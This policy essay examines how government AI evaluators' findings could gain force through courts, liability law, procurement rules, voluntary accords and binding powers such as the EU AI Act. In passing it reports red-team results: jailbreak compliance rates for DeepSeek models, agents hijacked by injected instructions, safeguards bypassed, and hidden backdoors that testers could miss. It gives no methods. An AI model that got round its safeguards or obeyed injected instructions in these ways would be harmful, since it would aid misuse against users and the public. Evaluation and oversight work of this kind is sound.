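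The Constitutional Court refused unanimously. It pointed out that the Commission, unlike the Public Protector, has no express power to take remedial action, and that its role is to cooperate rather than coerce. Meyer explains in *Can the South African Human Rights Commission issue binding directives* that if a company ignores the Commission's findings, nobody can simply ask a court to enforce them, and someone has to argue the whole dispute again. Meyer's firm represented a group that intervened in the case, but his account matches the court's reasoning as GroundUp reports it.

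### Why the English test doesn't reach companies

In 2016, the UK Supreme Court considered a case about an ombudsman's recommendations to a private recipient, a family doctor in Northern Ireland. A patient with chest pains had died of a heart attack in January 2009 after a series of delays. The ombudsman, called the Complaints Commissioner, found failings in the doctor's practice and recommended that it change its procedures and pay the widow £10,000. The doctor apologised and made the changes but declined to pay. The Commissioner threatened to report the refusal to the Northern Ireland Assembly.

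*In the matter of an application by JR55 for Judicial Review* (Sumption, 2016) held that the Commissioner could neither recommend the payment nor make the threatened report. Public bodies have a duty not to reject an ombudsman's conclusions irrationally, but the doctor was a private contractor to the health service and owed no such duty. An AI developer that sells its models to the public is even further from being a public body.

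The Commissioner had argued that his recommendations worked through publicity and so didn't need legal force. Sumption accepted that ombudsmen influence government departments this way, but thought it unfair to use the same pressure on a private individual, who had little chance to contest the findings in court. That part of the judgment depended on a law that has since been replaced by one with a wider power to make special reports. The judgment doesn't stop a government evaluator from publishing test results, but Sumption's concern about fairness is a good reason to let a developer respond before publishing a damaging finding.

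UK AISI would have trouble using the English test even against a minister. The Court of Appeal required cogent reasons because of what Parliament intended when it created the ombudsman in 1967. No Act of Parliament gives UK AISI the job of deciding whether a model is dangerous, so a minister who ignored its findings would probably have to meet only the ordinary standard of rationality.

### Findings as evidence against a developer

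A finding could still matter in an ordinary claim for damages. Someone harmed by an AI model would usually have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, which depends partly on what the developer knew. A dated report from a government tester is good evidence of what it knew. If OpenAI had taken six months instead of a day to fix the faults that the American evaluator found in ChatGPT Agent, and a criminal had used them to hijack an account, the victim's lawyer could have cited the report to show that the company knew about the faults.

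The victim would have to know the report existed, and most such reports are private. The victim's lawyers can demand documents once a case is under way, but they need enough evidence to get that far. They would also have to show that the reported fault caused the harm, which might be straightforward for a hijacked account but much harder for a biological attack whose planner had also used textbooks and other models.

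The US federal rules of evidence generally allow factual findings from a legally authorised government investigation as evidence in civil cases, unless the other side shows that they are untrustworthy. In 1988, in *Beech Aircraft v Rainey*, the US Supreme Court held that these findings can include an investigator's conclusions as well as facts. A developer could still argue that a test with some safeguards switched off is weak evidence about the product it sold.

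The law in the Northern Irish case went further, though only for public bodies. A person whom a public body had treated badly could sue it for damages, and the court had to accept the Commissioner's report as evidence of the facts unless someone proved otherwise. This rule is a useful model because it makes ignoring a finding riskier without making the finding binding. A legislature could apply it to a government evaluator's findings about AI models, but would have to give developers a fair chance to dispute the findings. The same kind of chance made the Equitable Life findings so hard to reject.

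### Standards and legal shields

Courts often look at published standards when they decide what reasonable care requires. A company that ignored a widely used standard has to explain why, although following one doesn't guarantee a win. An advisory body can therefore influence a lawsuit through its general guidance, even if it has never tested the model in question. NIST, the American evaluator's parent institute, publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, which some American states have referred to in their laws.

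Texas passed an AI law in 2025 that took effect in January 2026. It bans a short list of practices, such as building a system intended to encourage people to harm themselves, and only the state's attorney general can enforce it. A company has a defence if it discovers a violation through testing or feedback from others. It also has a defence if it finds the violation through an internal review and substantially follows NIST's guidance on generative AI or another recognised framework.

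Learning about a violation from an outside tester's report could therefore help a company's defence, which gives companies a reason to welcome testers. But the banned uses have little to do with the dangers that government evaluators mostly study, such as hacking and biological weapons.

Colorado's 2024 AI law, as first passed, required more of companies that wanted a similar defence. They had to find and correct a violation, and also comply with NIST's framework or an equivalent. The law covered discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, and legislators postponed it in 2025 before it took effect. Its original design is still a better way to give weight to findings, because it rewarded a company for fixing the fault. A defence that depends only on following a framework mostly rewards good procedures, and a company with good procedures can still release a model with weak safeguards.

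### Broken promises

A developer can also break the law by misleading the public. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, and states have similar laws. In such a case, the main question is whether the company's claims were true, so nobody has to decide how safe a model ought to be.

Suppose a developer claims in a system card that its model's safeguards reliably block help with biological weapons, even though it has an unanswered report from UK AISI describing an easy way around them. The report would be strong evidence that the claim was misleading. It would be much less useful if the developer had claimed only to "take biological risks seriously", which is almost impossible to disprove.

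Deception law therefore gives findings the most weight against developers that make specific promises. Unfortunately, this means a developer can reduce its legal risk by promising less. Several leading developers have already weakened their commitments to pause development. Competition seems to be the main reason, but fear of lawsuits would also encourage them to promise less.

### Should findings be kept out of court?

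The National Transportation Safety Board is an advisory body, and U.S. law bars any part of its accident reports from being used as evidence in lawsuits for damages over those accidents (49 U.S.C. § 1154). A similar rule covers the Chemical Safety Board's conclusions.

The usual justification for the rule is that it encourages candour. The NTSB relies on manufacturers and airlines to help with its investigations, because they know the equipment best. An engineer is more likely to point out a design flaw if the NTSB's conclusion can't be used to win a lawsuit against the engineer's employer. The rule also helps keep investigators from writing their reports with a jury in mind.

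Victims who sue over a crash can't use the NTSB board's conclusions as evidence, so they have to hire their own experts to prove what the board may already have established. Their lawyers can use the investigators' factual reports, which the NTSB treats separately from those conclusions, and this reduces the burden. It is hard to know how much more candid the rule makes companies, because they have other reasons to help find the cause of a crash, including the need to prevent the next one.

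The argument for protection is in one respect stronger for AI evaluators than for the NTSB. The NTSB can subpoena witnesses and records, so a company that fears a lawsuit still has to cooperate. A developer can refuse the British and American evaluators access or insist that they report faults only by phone, and its lawyers might well advise one or the other if every finding could become evidence against it.

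But NTSB reports come after a crash, whereas AI testers often find faults before anyone is hurt. Keeping the testers' findings out of court entirely would remove one of the few reasons a developer has to pay for an expensive fix when the public doesn't know about the fault.

A better rule would protect a finding only if the developer acted on it. For example, a law could keep a tester's report out of court if the developer fixed the fault within 60 days and the tester confirmed the fix, and allow it as evidence otherwise. Developers would then have a reason to share their models and to repair them. Deciding what counts as fixed is difficult, because UK AISI could still find ways around OpenAI's safeguards after several rounds of repairs. The law could treat a fault as fixed if the reported attack no longer worked and the developer had made a reasonable effort to stop similar ones. Evaluators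 would need staff to retest models and defend their results in court, which would be a heavy burden for the American centre on its present budget.

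## Can government purchasing give force to an evaluator's findings?

A government can influence suppliers without a court or a regulator by buying only products that have passed a certain test. Suppliers that want its business then have a reason to pass, even when the body that wrote the test has no power over them. American rules for buying encryption have worked this way since the 1990s. But in late 2026, none of the main American or British rules for buying AI required an evaluation by CAISI or UK AISI.

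### From a voluntary test to a condition of sale

An advisory body first writes a voluntary test or standard. A government purchasing rule then refers to it, so officials can accept only products that meet it. Suppliers meet it to stay eligible, and they often sell the same version to everyone because a separate government version would cost more to maintain. Private buyers may then copy the rule into their own contracts, which saves them from designing a test.

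The advisory body controls only the test. Someone else has to write the purchasing rule, and suppliers have to want the contracts enough to comply.

NIST's guidelines are voluntary, but defence contracts now require compliance with SP 800-171, its guideline on protecting sensitive government information, as Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* points out. For years, contractors largely vouched for their own compliance. Enough fell short that the Pentagon decided to phase in outside assessments.

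Since 2014 the British government has similarly required suppliers on some contracts to hold a Cyber Essentials certificate, which covers basic protections against hacking. The National Cyber Security Centre, which oversees the scheme, advises companies but doesn't regulate them.

### How NIST got suppliers to test their encryption

A cryptographic module is the part of a product that encrypts data and manages the keys. In 1995 NIST and its Canadian partner set up a programme to check modules against a federal standard called FIPS 140. The supplier pays an accredited private laboratory to test its module. Government reviewers then check the laboratory's report and, if they approve it, add the module to a public list.

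US federal agencies must use a validated module whenever they rely on encryption to protect sensitive unclassified information. A 2002 law ended their power to waive this requirement. NIST treats data encrypted with an unvalidated module as unencrypted. NIST can't fine a supplier that skips the test, but the supplier loses those federal sales.

According to NIST's early figures, testing laboratories found security flaws in nearly half the modules they examined, and suppliers had to correct the flaws to get a certificate. Some suppliers would presumably have found the flaws themselves, but others probably would not have.

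FIPS 140 also spread well beyond American agencies. Apple and Microsoft put validated modules in ordinary iPhones and Windows computers, and the international standard for cryptographic modules grew out of the American one. American health regulators also point to validated encryption as one way for a hospital to avoid notifying patients when someone steals their data. That last example is another government rule, though, so it is weak evidence of what private buyers choose for themselves.

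The main drawback is delay. In the early 2020s suppliers could wait more than a year for the government to review a laboratory's report, and in 2024 NIST started issuing interim certificates to reduce the backlog. NIST approved the latest version of the standard in 2019 but planned to keep accepting certificates under the previous one until September 2026.

A certificate covers a particular version of a module, so fixing a bug can mean paying for more tests. In 2013 the developers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, learned that one of the random-number generators in their validated module didn't work. They decided not to fix it, because changing the module would be expensive and evidently nobody was using that generator.

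NIST had approved the generator's design, known as Dual EC, but researchers also suspected that the US National Security Agency had built a back door into it. NIST withdrew its approval in 2014. A purchasing rule can therefore also spread a bad standard.

An AI version of this system would have two further problems. Developers replace their models every few months, so after a year's wait agencies would be choosing among obsolete ones. AI models are also harder to test than encryption. A laboratory can test encryption by feeding in a known message and comparing the output with the correct answer, but it can't prove that no phrasing will ever get a model to explain how to make a nerve agent. An AI certificate could at most confirm that a particular model had withstood a certain amount of expert testing on a certain date.

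### What the rules for buying AI require

The White House budget office sets the general rules for how US agencies buy AI. Its April 2025 memo, M-25-22, is the basis for the contract terms that followed, according to *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026). In December 2025 the office added guidance against buying models with "ideological biases or social agendas". Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* explains that contractors must tell agencies how their models are built, trained or modified. The guidance doesn't ban any particular model, and it exempts open-source models and national security systems.

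The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, then wrote a standard contract clause. It published a draft in March 2026 and revised it after two rounds of comments. The final version took effect on 19 October, ahead of formal rulemaking. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, describes its main terms:

- The government can run automated assessments of a language model for bias, truthfulness, safety and anything else it chooses.
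- It can suspend use of the model at any time.
- The contractor has seven days to report a material change that materially weakens the model's safety guardrails, makes its output more biased or degrades its performance.

None of these rules requires a CAISI evaluation, but the GSA clause would let an agency act on one. If CAISI reported that a model's safeguards had failed, the agency could stop using the model that day. It wouldn't have to, though, and the developer could keep selling to other agencies.

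The June draft would have let agencies suspend a model "until performance issues are satisfactorily addressed". The final wording gives agencies more freedom but drops this link between fixing a fault and getting the business back. The draft would probably have given more force to an evaluator's findings, because it gave the developer a clear reason to fix the fault.

CAISSI has more influence over how agencies compare models. In March 2026, under its earlier name, it agreed to help GSA with USAi, a platform where agencies try out AI tools before adopting them. According to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), the work includes guidelines for assessing models before agencies deploy them and tools for measuring performance afterwards. MeriTalk's *GSA, NIST Launch AI Evaluation Standards Partnership* reports that the centre will also choose benchmarks and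 do some hands-on testing.

More than 25 agencies were using USAi by June, and GSA planned to add 16 more by the end of the year (Bordoloi, 2026, *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies*). If CAISI's benchmarks shape what those agencies buy, developers will have a reason to do well on them even without a formal requirement. There is no public evidence yet that this has happened.

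The centre is also writing a document that a buying rule could one day refer to. According to NIST, the centre is taking comments until February 2027 on draft practices for measuring "uplift", which is how much a model adds to what people can do without it.

The Pentagon may rely on its own testers instead. The defence act for 2026 creates a team there to assess AI models, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. The White House science office was also due to introduce evaluation standards for national security purchases in October 2026, according to SamSearch's *OSTP Advances AI Procurement Standards for National Security Agencies* (2026).

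British guidance is looser. The government's AI Playbook, published in February 2025, advises departments on choosing and managing AI systems, and a separate procurement note suggests questions about how bidders use AI. Neither requires a UK AISI evaluation.

In November 2026, Cavanaugh and Camilleri proposed that UK AISI help set requirements for firms that test AI for uses such as critical national infrastructure. The national accreditation service would certify firms that met them, and government buyers could choose from the list of certified firms. This resembles the encryption programme, where private laboratories do most of the testing. The arrangement would suit a small evaluator, though someone would have to check that the firms weren't lenient with the developers paying them.

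There are early signs of private interest in the American terms. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, recommends that companies copy the part of the GSA clause that gives buyers notice of a model change and access to the replacement for testing. This is one blogger's advice, published about five weeks after the clause took effect, and Zava warns private buyers not to assume they have GSA's bargaining power.

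### Tests of Chinese models

An evaluator can give buyers information about some models without an access agreement, as CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models show. Many Chinese developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so CAISI could test DeepSeek's V4 Pro on cloud computers without asking DeepSeek for access.

The centre's first major evaluation, in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the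 user's task.

The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, used the results to argue that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". Such a convenient conclusion might make buyers suspicious, but the centre's later evaluations were less one-sided. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) found that V4 was cheaper to use than the most cost-competitive comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, found that the Chinese model blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, but seemed to resist hijacking better than other Chinese open-weight models.

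The V4 evaluation also gave buyers a check on the developer's claims. V4 appeared about as capable as American models released two months earlier, according to DeepSeek's own figures. CAISI chose its benchmarks in advance and included some that weren't public. On its tests, V4 performed more like GPT-5, which was eight months old.

These evaluations can be quick. CAISI finished testing the GLM-5.2 model 22 days after its release, and it published the joint British and American results on Kimi K3 a week after that model came out. Testing Kimi K3 that early meant working before its weights were available to download, and the testers ran only a limited set of hacking tests because of how the model was hosted, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

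Both sets of results came out during CAISI's halt to publication, which evidently had exceptions.

There is little sign that buyers acted on any of these findings. The Navy and the Pentagon had already stopped staff from using DeepSeek in early 2025, months before the first evaluation. Congress later restricted the Pentagon's use of AI from DeepSeek and High Flyer, the investment firm behind it. According to AGORA's summary, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, the law identifies the restricted models by their developer, so DeepSeek couldn't regain eligibility simply by doing better on CAISI's tests.

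Some politicians want to go further without waiting for tests. Senator Tom Cotton asked the administration to bar agencies and contractors from using any Chinese model, arguing that "auditing produces limited assurances" because a model could contain hidden back doors (Semafor's *Republican urges Trump administration to ban Chinese AI for contractors*). The objection is serious, since testers can miss a back door that only an unusual input activates. But a ban based only on nationality gives developers no reason to fix the faults that testers find.

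Private companies moved in the opposite direction. In July 2026, ten months after the first DeepSeek evaluation, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that American companies were increasingly using Chinese open models because they were cheap and nearly as good as American ones. Some of those companies may have read CAISI's warnings and added their own safeguards, while others may never have heard of the warnings.

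Microsoft is the only major American cloud provider that has publicly claimed to have tested a particular Chinese model, according to Just Security. Microsoft now leaves customers to evaluate models it doesn't sell directly, according to its documentation. Regular government tests could help many buyers with these evaluations. Just Security estimates that a robust testing operation would cost $60 million a year, six times CAISI's budget.

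### How much is government business worth to a developer?

In July 2025 Anthropic signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and the Pentagon made similar deals with OpenAI, Google and xAI that summer. *The Wall Street Journal* put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion in late November 2026. Even if the Pentagon spent the full $200 million in one year, it would amount to only 0.4% of that revenue:

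$200 million ÷ $50,000 million = 0.004

OpenAI takes in that much in about a day and a half. Government spending would have to reach $2.5 billion a year, or more than 12 such contracts, to make up 5% of its revenue.

The contract could cover the cost of a routine test or a patch many times over, but it might not make up for a delayed model. If a buying rule held up a new release by one month, and the delay cost OpenAI 5% of that month's revenue, the company would lose about $208 million, slightly more than the whole contract. On revenue alone, purchasing is therefore much better suited to getting tests and patches than to stopping a launch.

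Developers value government customers for more than revenue. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their chatbots to federal agencies for $1. They presumably hoped that officials would get used to the products and pay more later. A government contract also reassures cautious private customers, such as banks. Classified work requires security clearances. A company generally needs a government sponsor to get them, and having them helps it compete for later contracts.

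Government buyers also affect what their suppliers use. A large defence contractor may prefer to give all its staff one AI model, and if the Pentagon won't allow that model on military work, the contractor may drop it altogether. The developer could then lose much more than its own government contract, though there is no good public estimate of how much more. The 0.4% figure is a reasonable measure of the direct revenue, but it probably understates the pressure a government can apply.

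### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the US government used its purchasing power against Anthropic over limits the company had placed on its Claude models. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using the models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". The Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose.

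Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute from the court's opinion. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to agree. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant supply chain risk. Three days later, the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

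A supply chain designation goes beyond ending a contract because it also restricts what other contractors can use. Axios reported in *The U.S. government is treating DeepSeek better than Anthropic* (2026) that the Pentagon had only stopped its own employees from using DeepSeek.

The Pentagon and Anthropic both had defensible reasons for the terms they wanted. An army may not want to depend on a supplier that can decide which lawful missions its product supports, and Anthropic wanted limits because people can reasonably doubt that current models are reliable enough to choose whom to kill. Neither position rested on a government evaluator's finding. The Pentagon was using its power as a customer to remove restrictions, some of which Anthropic regarded as safety measures.

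Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two legal powers. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled for the company. She found that Claude posed no meaningful threat to national security and that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

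On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found enough support for the Pentagon's conclusion that continued use of Claude was a national security risk. The ruling supports restrictions on the military's use of Claude and on contractors' use of it for Pentagon work (Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026)).

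On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (November 2026), Morse predicted that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed three major pro-government rulings since 2018.

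The pressure didn't make Anthropic accept the Pentagon's terms. The company gave up a large customer and went to court, which suggests that even severe purchasing pressure may not move a developer on a matter of principle. A developer might give in more easily to a demand for a routine safety test, which would be less burdensome and harder to object to in public.

If CAISSI's evaluations became a condition of federal contracts, the administration awarding those contracts would also decide which findings counted. It could require strong safeguards against biological weapons, but it could also mark a model down for refusing military tasks. The clause GSA adopted in October already lets the government assess "unsolicited ideological content" as well as safety.

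Even if Anthropic won a final victory, the government could still choose its suppliers. Judge Lin's order blocks the wider campaign against the company but lets the Pentagon stop using Claude and buy from someone else (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

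## Would binding powers make government AI evaluators more influential?

A government evaluator that can only advise needs a customer, a judge or a minister to act on its findings. A legislature could instead give it several kinds of legal power. A right to see models before release would probably help a great deal, since British testers lacked access to an important model for weeks in 2026. A power to block releases could force the expensive changes that advice has not visibly produced. But it is also the easiest power to misuse or leave unused, and evidence from older oversight bodies is mixed.

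### Why advice may work less well on AI developers

Unlike a British hospital or council, an AI developer answers to its owners rather than to elected politicians. MPs can invite its executives to give evidence, but most leading developers are American or Chinese, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee described such companies as beyond the UK's legal reach. Leading developers are also rich enough to absorb a fine that would seriously hurt a hospital.

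There are few leading AI developers, so each refusal to cooperate does more damage. If one hospital ignores an ombudsman, hundreds of others still listen. If one of the three or four leading developers stops sharing its models, the evaluator can no longer examine a large part of the field. But a small institute can get to know everyone it needs to persuade, which an ombudsman overseeing hundreds of hospitals cannot do.

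Delay is a bigger problem. The British parliamentary ombudsman checks on an organisation after six months, and aviation recommendations closed by American crash investigators had been open for nearly four years on average. Anthropic released a successor to Claude Mythos 5 after about three months. A late recommendation can still improve the next model, which may have the same fault, but it doesn't protect people who are at risk in the meantime.

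The committee also pointed out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee action when the government and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. Companies currently decide which risks are acceptable, and the committee wants ministers, who are accountable to Parliament, to decide instead.

### How well have developers kept their promises?

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Nine more companies joined later. The commitments included having outsiders test their models before release, publishing reports on what the models could do, and protecting the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft.

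Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into a detailed scoring guide and graded all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

A company that protected its weights well but said nothing about it got the same zero as one that did nothing. Companies have decent reasons not to publish their security measures, but outsiders can't tell the two kinds of company apart, and the commitments gave nobody the job of checking. The researchers recommended that companies disclose how they meet such promises in a form that others can verify.

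A later promise was easier to check. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish policies for handling severe risks from their models, and four more joined afterwards. Their deadline was the next summit, in February 2025. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

The 12 companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, so the promise reached most of the important developers. But publishing a policy is easier than following it. Those four developers later weakened or dropped promises to pause development, and nothing in the Seoul agreement stopped them. Voluntary promises also have the least effect on the company that cares least about safety, which may be the one most likely to release something dangerous.

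### The White House accord

The newest set of promises dates from 29 September 2026, when President Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that it expects of companies that train and deploy the most advanced models:

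1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the fixes happen.

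The fourth layer is the most promising because it includes the OpenAI committee that has asked for delays. If the companies let government evaluators report to committees like this one, the accord could do some good without any new law.

But the auditor reports to the company's board, and the accord doesn't specify who would notice if a company skipped the audit or ignored its results, or any penalty for doing so. A financial auditor also works for the company it examines, but the law sets the auditor's duties and a regulator can punish a bad audit. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), he was also considering a 10-person board to police the safety of AI tools but did not say who might sit on it.

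Those on the signatories' side disagreed about how much the accord had achieved. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

Two months is too short to judge compliance. Anthropic and OpenAI have since brought outside evaluators into their offices, which fits the third layer. But Anthropic had announced its plan that same month and may well have gone ahead anyway. A simple early test would be whether all six companies name their auditor and say what it may publish.

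### The case for leaving ombudsmen without powers

Many people who study ombudsmen think ombudsmen should not be able to give orders. Brian Thompson, a legal scholar at the University of Liverpool, argued this when Northern Ireland was redesigning its ombudsman's office. In *Submission of Evidence on the Northern Ireland Public Services Ombudsperson Bill*, he pointed out that public bodies carry out the vast majority of recommendations, sometimes grudgingly. He also thought elected politicians were better placed than judges to deal with a refusal, because many of the faults that ombudsmen find break no law.

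Northern Ireland had tried the alternative by letting people go to a county court if they were unhappy with the remedy they got after a complaint against certain public bodies. Thompson found that people had used this route overwhelmingly for employment disputes, and that nobody had used it for almost 30 years. He accepted that it might deter refusals, but feared it could upset an arrangement in which public bodies usually cooperate.

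Thompson, Richard Kirkham and Trevor Buck had set out the argument more fully in a 2008 article on what happens when governments reject an ombudsman's report. An ombudsman who has to persuade people must first test her own reasoning. Public bodies that don't fear an order may also be more willing to work with her on wider improvements. If her conclusions were binding, they would have more reason to fight each one in court, and they could object that she reached it without cross-examination and that they have no proper right of appeal.

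The three authors themselves called the extent of this danger debatable, and noted that several private-sector ombudsmen can bind the companies they investigate without any major drawbacks having come to light. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service, for example, can make a bank compensate a customer. This is a more relevant precedent for AI developers than hospitals are, although a bank knows that its regulator can also take away its licence.

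English councils show that persuasion can work. They once left up to 6% of their ombudsman's recommendations unimplemented, which led to calls for legal enforcement. The government instead required councils that persistently refused to publish an explanation in a local newspaper. Compliance didn't improve immediately, but by 2008 it was usually above 99%. But an AI evaluator can't wait years for a culture of cooperation to develop while developers release several models a year.

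Thompson's argument also relies on ombudsmen being able to make a special report to an elected assembly as a substitute for legal force. Private developers don't answer to such an assembly, so his reasons for keeping ombudsmen advisory are much weaker when applied to AI.

Binding powers might make companies less cooperative. OpenAI gave UK AISI a good deal of internal information that it didn't have to share. A company facing a possible ban might hand over only what the law required.

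### Recommending compared with ordering

Access-to-information laws allow a rare comparison, because the body that hears appeals can order a government office to release documents in some countries but can only recommend it in others. *More Power to You?* (Holsen and Pasquier, 2019) compares two bodies that can give orders, in Scotland and India, with two that can't, in Germany and Switzerland. It draws on 37 interviews from 2010 and 2011 with the bodies' staff, government officials, people who had appealed and outside experts.

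Roughly the same share of appeals led to disclosure in Switzerland as in Scotland. In India, officials complied with only 20% to 30% of the decisions requiring full disclosure, according to an analysis of more than 7,500 decisions that the researchers cite. The Indian commissioners could fine officials, but by one estimate they did so in only 0.3% of cases between 2005 and August 2008. The commission had no means of collecting unpaid fines.

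The match between the Swiss and Scottish results is weaker evidence than it looks. The comparison covers only two countries, whose appeals may have differed in difficulty, and there wasn't enough data to add Germany or India. The Scottish commissioner's power to issue binding decisions may also have affected the results there, even when the commissioner didn't use it. In 2010, 37% of the Scottish appeals that closed during an investigation ended in an informal settlement, and the public authorities that settled knew the alternative was a binding decision.

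The Scottish commissioner had never taken an authority to court for contempt, but he and his head of enforcement considered the power to do so essential. They recalled that authorities had ignored an earlier disclosure code that had no legal force. Swiss staff said they would like the power too. Officials tend to want more authority, so their opinions aren't decisive, but the earlier Scottish code is a useful comparison because it covered the same sort of request.

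India's experience suggests that a power nobody uses can do harm by teaching people that they can safely disobey orders. One expert told Holsen and Pasquier that an official might expect few people to appeal, appeals to take months, and no consequences for refusing even if the commission orders disclosure. An advisory body avoids this harm because it issues no orders.

From 1983 until 2019, Canada's federal information commissioner could only recommend disclosure. Between 1999 and 2002, the commissioner's office issued 36 subpoenas to officials and gave departments low marks in public report cards. Research that Holsen and Pasquier cite found that these tactics increased animosity and damaged trust. Advisory bodies can therefore lose goodwill too, if pressure is the only tool they have left.

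In June 2019 a new law let the commissioner order disclosure. Previously, when an institution refused to release documents, someone who wanted them had to go to court. Now an institution that objects to an order has to ask the Federal Court to review it. This change is probably the most useful part of the reform, because an institution can no longer legally keep documents secret by doing nothing.

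Some institutions still did nothing. The commissioner, Caroline Maynard, has had to ask the Federal Court to make the defence department follow orders it had neither obeyed nor challenged. She can't fine an institution, and her orders don't automatically have the force of a court's. It is hard to say whether Canadians now get more information, because the pandemic began nine months after the change and slowed government offices everywhere.

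### Does advice work because law may follow?

An evaluator could stay advisory and still gain influence from the prospect of binding law. A developer that expects rules has a reason to follow the evaluator's advice early, either to make the rules seem unnecessary or to avoid an expensive change later.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) seems comfortable with something like this position. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) states that the institute "is not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". The institute wants to work with them on best practice that could later inform formal technical standards. The White House accord similarly states that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law.

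Some evidence supports the idea. Five leading developers published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached, and Scottish authorities settled appeals that could have ended in an order. But in both examples the law already existed, and it is much less clear that a law that might pass has the same effect.

A possible law also has to be believable, and British ministers have made theirs less believable. On 6 December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that a law to regulate the most advanced AI could lead to Britain losing access to it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* that officials also feared UK AISI could lose its early access to American models if Britain created a new regulator.

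The fear has some basis. Smith, who opposes the government's plans, cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, compared with the United States, developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, which has a much stricter AI law. The gap is only four percentage points, and some of it may be due to privacy law, so the figures suggest that a strict AI law makes a modest difference to access. But they cover past releases, and a developer might react more strongly to a law that could stop a launch.

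Publicly ruling out a legal duty gives developers something they want and asks for nothing in return, though Reynolds may be right that Britain can't regulate these companies alone. He could have said that the government would legislate unless developers gave UK AISI a written guarantee of access. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee that called for new powers, says Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

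UK AISI could use its own records to test whether the prospect of legislation influences developers. If it does, developers should respond to the institute's reports faster when legislation looks likely than when a minister has just dismissed it.

### Powers in force and on the table

The European Union already has binding powers over AI developers. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act, passed in 2024, has let the European Commission enforce the rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office. The office can demand documents and require access to a model so that its staff or independent experts can test it. If a test raises a serious and well-supported concern about a large-scale risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal.

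Fines can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, or about 11 days' revenue.

The Act doesn't require developers to get approval before a release, and the Commission can start with a "structured dialogue" instead of an order. If, during these talks, the developer offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that offer binding. This keeps much of what Thompson values in ombudsmen, because the company can help design the remedy, but it can't quietly drop the promise. Four months is too short to show whether the Commission will use its powers firmly, and the Indian example suggests that firm enforcement matters as much as the text of the law.

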